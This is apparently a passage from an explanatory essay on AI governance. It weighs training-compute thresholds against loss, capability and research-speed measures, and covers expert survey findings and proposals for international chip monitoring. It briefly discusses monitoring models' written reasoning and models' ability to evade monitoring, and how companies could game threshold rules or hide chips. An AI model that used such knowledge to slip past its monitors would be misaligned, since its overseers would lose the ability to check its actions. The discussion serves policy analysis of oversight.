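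The audit also does not test the choice a compute limit would create between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Researchers would need two models of equal overall ability, one with strong pretraining and light reinforcement learning and the other with the reverse. The four Claude models differ in overall ability as well as in pretraining.

OpenAI worries that people will have less to monitor, because models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts that this happens, but expects the AI systems that do the monitoring to improve too. If so, stronger pretraining helps both the monitored models and their monitors, and neither OpenAI nor Kaplan's company has shown which will gain more.

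### Several measures instead of one

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures:

- general ability after all training, for example with a capabilities index;
- the ability to evade monitoring;
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved in it.

Independent evaluators with access similar to employees' would test models before release. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Kaplan also supports a waiting period, proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that would give evaluators some days to examine a new internal model before the company used it for AI research.

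With this set of measures, o3 would have stood out for its high AECI even though its loss was unremarkable. But a company would need a rule for cases in which the measures conflict. False alarms become more common if any one measure can trigger a limit. If a limit takes effect only when every measure triggers it, a company can avoid it by holding down whichever measure is easiest to manipulate. Measuring research speed also brings back the disputes about baselines and causes that a single number was supposed to avoid.

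### The case for keeping a compute line

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long. It can measure loss only after pretraining, and general ability only after the later stages. Each successive measure gives more information about the finished model but leaves less time to prepare. If a safeguard takes six months to build, a compute limit that a company can apply at the planning stage is useful even if it is crude.

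Compute is also hard to dispute. A change in method took o3's score on laboratory questions below the median expert's, but no such change can alter how many operations a training run took. Purchases of chips and electricity leave records outside the company.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* and found them divided on how much weight to give these advantages. Some valued compute lines because outsiders can verify them, while others thought that companies would get around them or that progress would quickly make them useless. They widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. The respondents were not a random sample, and they answered before the disclosures of 2026, which support the critics' point about progress.

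A compute line therefore works best as a first filter for finding models that need closer examination. Most software developers never come near 10²⁵ operations, so they are spared the testing. If crossing the line only triggers a notification and some tests, a false alarm does little harm compared with missing a dangerous model, so the line should be low. The EU's line works better for this than California's because it is ten times lower and the Commission can correct mistakes on either side of it.

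Efficiency gains are a more serious problem for proposals that rely on compute to control who can build dangerous models. The forum post by backslashN describes plans for international agreements in which governments would monitor every large group of chips. Performing 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 chips like those in the Llama example, running for three months. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, then after two years training an equally capable model would take only about 900 chips, which are much easier to hide.

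Some researchers would limit a company's total compute for AI development instead of the size of a single training run. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to run experiments and generate data as well as to train models. A limit on the total would cover these uses, but someone would have to decide which work counts. Westover and Sheffield propose a definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026) and acknowledge that its boundaries are fuzzy. They would rather count some harmless work than let a company relabel the work that matters.
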